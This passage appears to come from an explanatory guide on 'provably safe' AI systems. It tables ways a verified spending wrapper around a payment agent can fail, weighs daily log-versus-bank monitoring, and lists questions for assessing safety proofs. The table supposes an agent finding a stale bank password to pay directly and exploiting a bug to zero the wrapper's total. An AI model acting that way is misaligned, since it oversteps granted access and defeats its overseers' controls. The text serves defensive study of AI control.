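| Action parser | The wrapper reads "1.000" as one pound, and the payment tool reads it as a thousand | The wrapper's total differs from the bank's | Proof, because the format is exact, and random testing |
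| Tool implementations | After losing its connection, the payment tool sends a payment twice | The bank records two payments and the wrapper one | Proof for small tools, testing for large ones, and monitoring |
| Complete mediation | The agent finds the bank password in an old file and pays someone directly | The bank records a payment that is missing from the wrapper's log | Proof that the kernel isolates the agent, attacks on the actual configuration, and monitoring |
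| Operating system | A bug lets the agent reset the wrapper's total to zero | The wrapper's log may look normal, but the bank's total exceeds the limit | Proof for a kernel such as seL4, and testing for the parts its proof assumes |
| Hardware | A bit in memory flips, or cache timing reveals a password | The flipped bit may cause a crash or a wrong total, but the leak leaves no trace | Error-correcting memory, testing, and a separate computer for the agent |
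| World model | The bank reports that a payment failed but completes it the next day | The account holds less than the wrapper predicts | Testing with the bank's system, and monitoring |
| Proof checker and compiler | The compiler turns a correct check into wrong machine code | The compiled wrapper allows a payment that the proof rules out | A second checker, a verified compiler, and tests of the compiled wrapper |

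Comparing the wrapper's log with the bank's records every day would catch many of these failures, because neither the agent nor the wrapper can alter the bank's records. The comparison takes little effort and doesn't depend on guessing in advance which item will fail, but it catches a failure only after the money has gone. The company should rely more on prevention where secrets are involved, because a leaked password can't be recalled the way a payment sometimes can.

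The table also shows how much a proof can achieve. Suppose that a proof lowers the chance of a serious bug in the wrapper's logic from 5% to almost zero, and that each of the eight items has a 1% chance of failing. If these chances are independent, the overall chance of failure falls from about 12% to about 8%, and no further work on the proof can lower it more. The figures would be worse against an attacker or a capable agent, since either can try each item in turn.

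### Questions to ask about a "provably safe" AI system

1. What is the theorem, in its formal version as well as in English? If nobody can produce the formal version, there is no proof to assess.
2. Is it about the network, the software around it, or something the AI produced? A proof about a wrapper doesn't show that the model inside is honest.
3. What harmful thing could the system do without violating the theorem? People who understand their own specification can usually give an example at once.
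4. Does the proof cover the version that is running? A different processor, another round of training or a lower numerical precision can each make it inapplicable.
5. When did someone last run the whole proof, and which statements did the tool accept without proof? The libcrux developers could have found their wrong specifications by asking this.
6. Where is the list of assumptions, and who has tested each of them? An answer that mentions only the proof checker is a bad sign.
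7. How does data get into and out of the proved part, and who wrote that code?
8. Who has tried to break the system, for how long, and with what access? A report that lists no problems at all may mean that nobody looked very hard.
9. If one of the assumptions is false, how will anyone find out, and will it still be possible to undo the damage?
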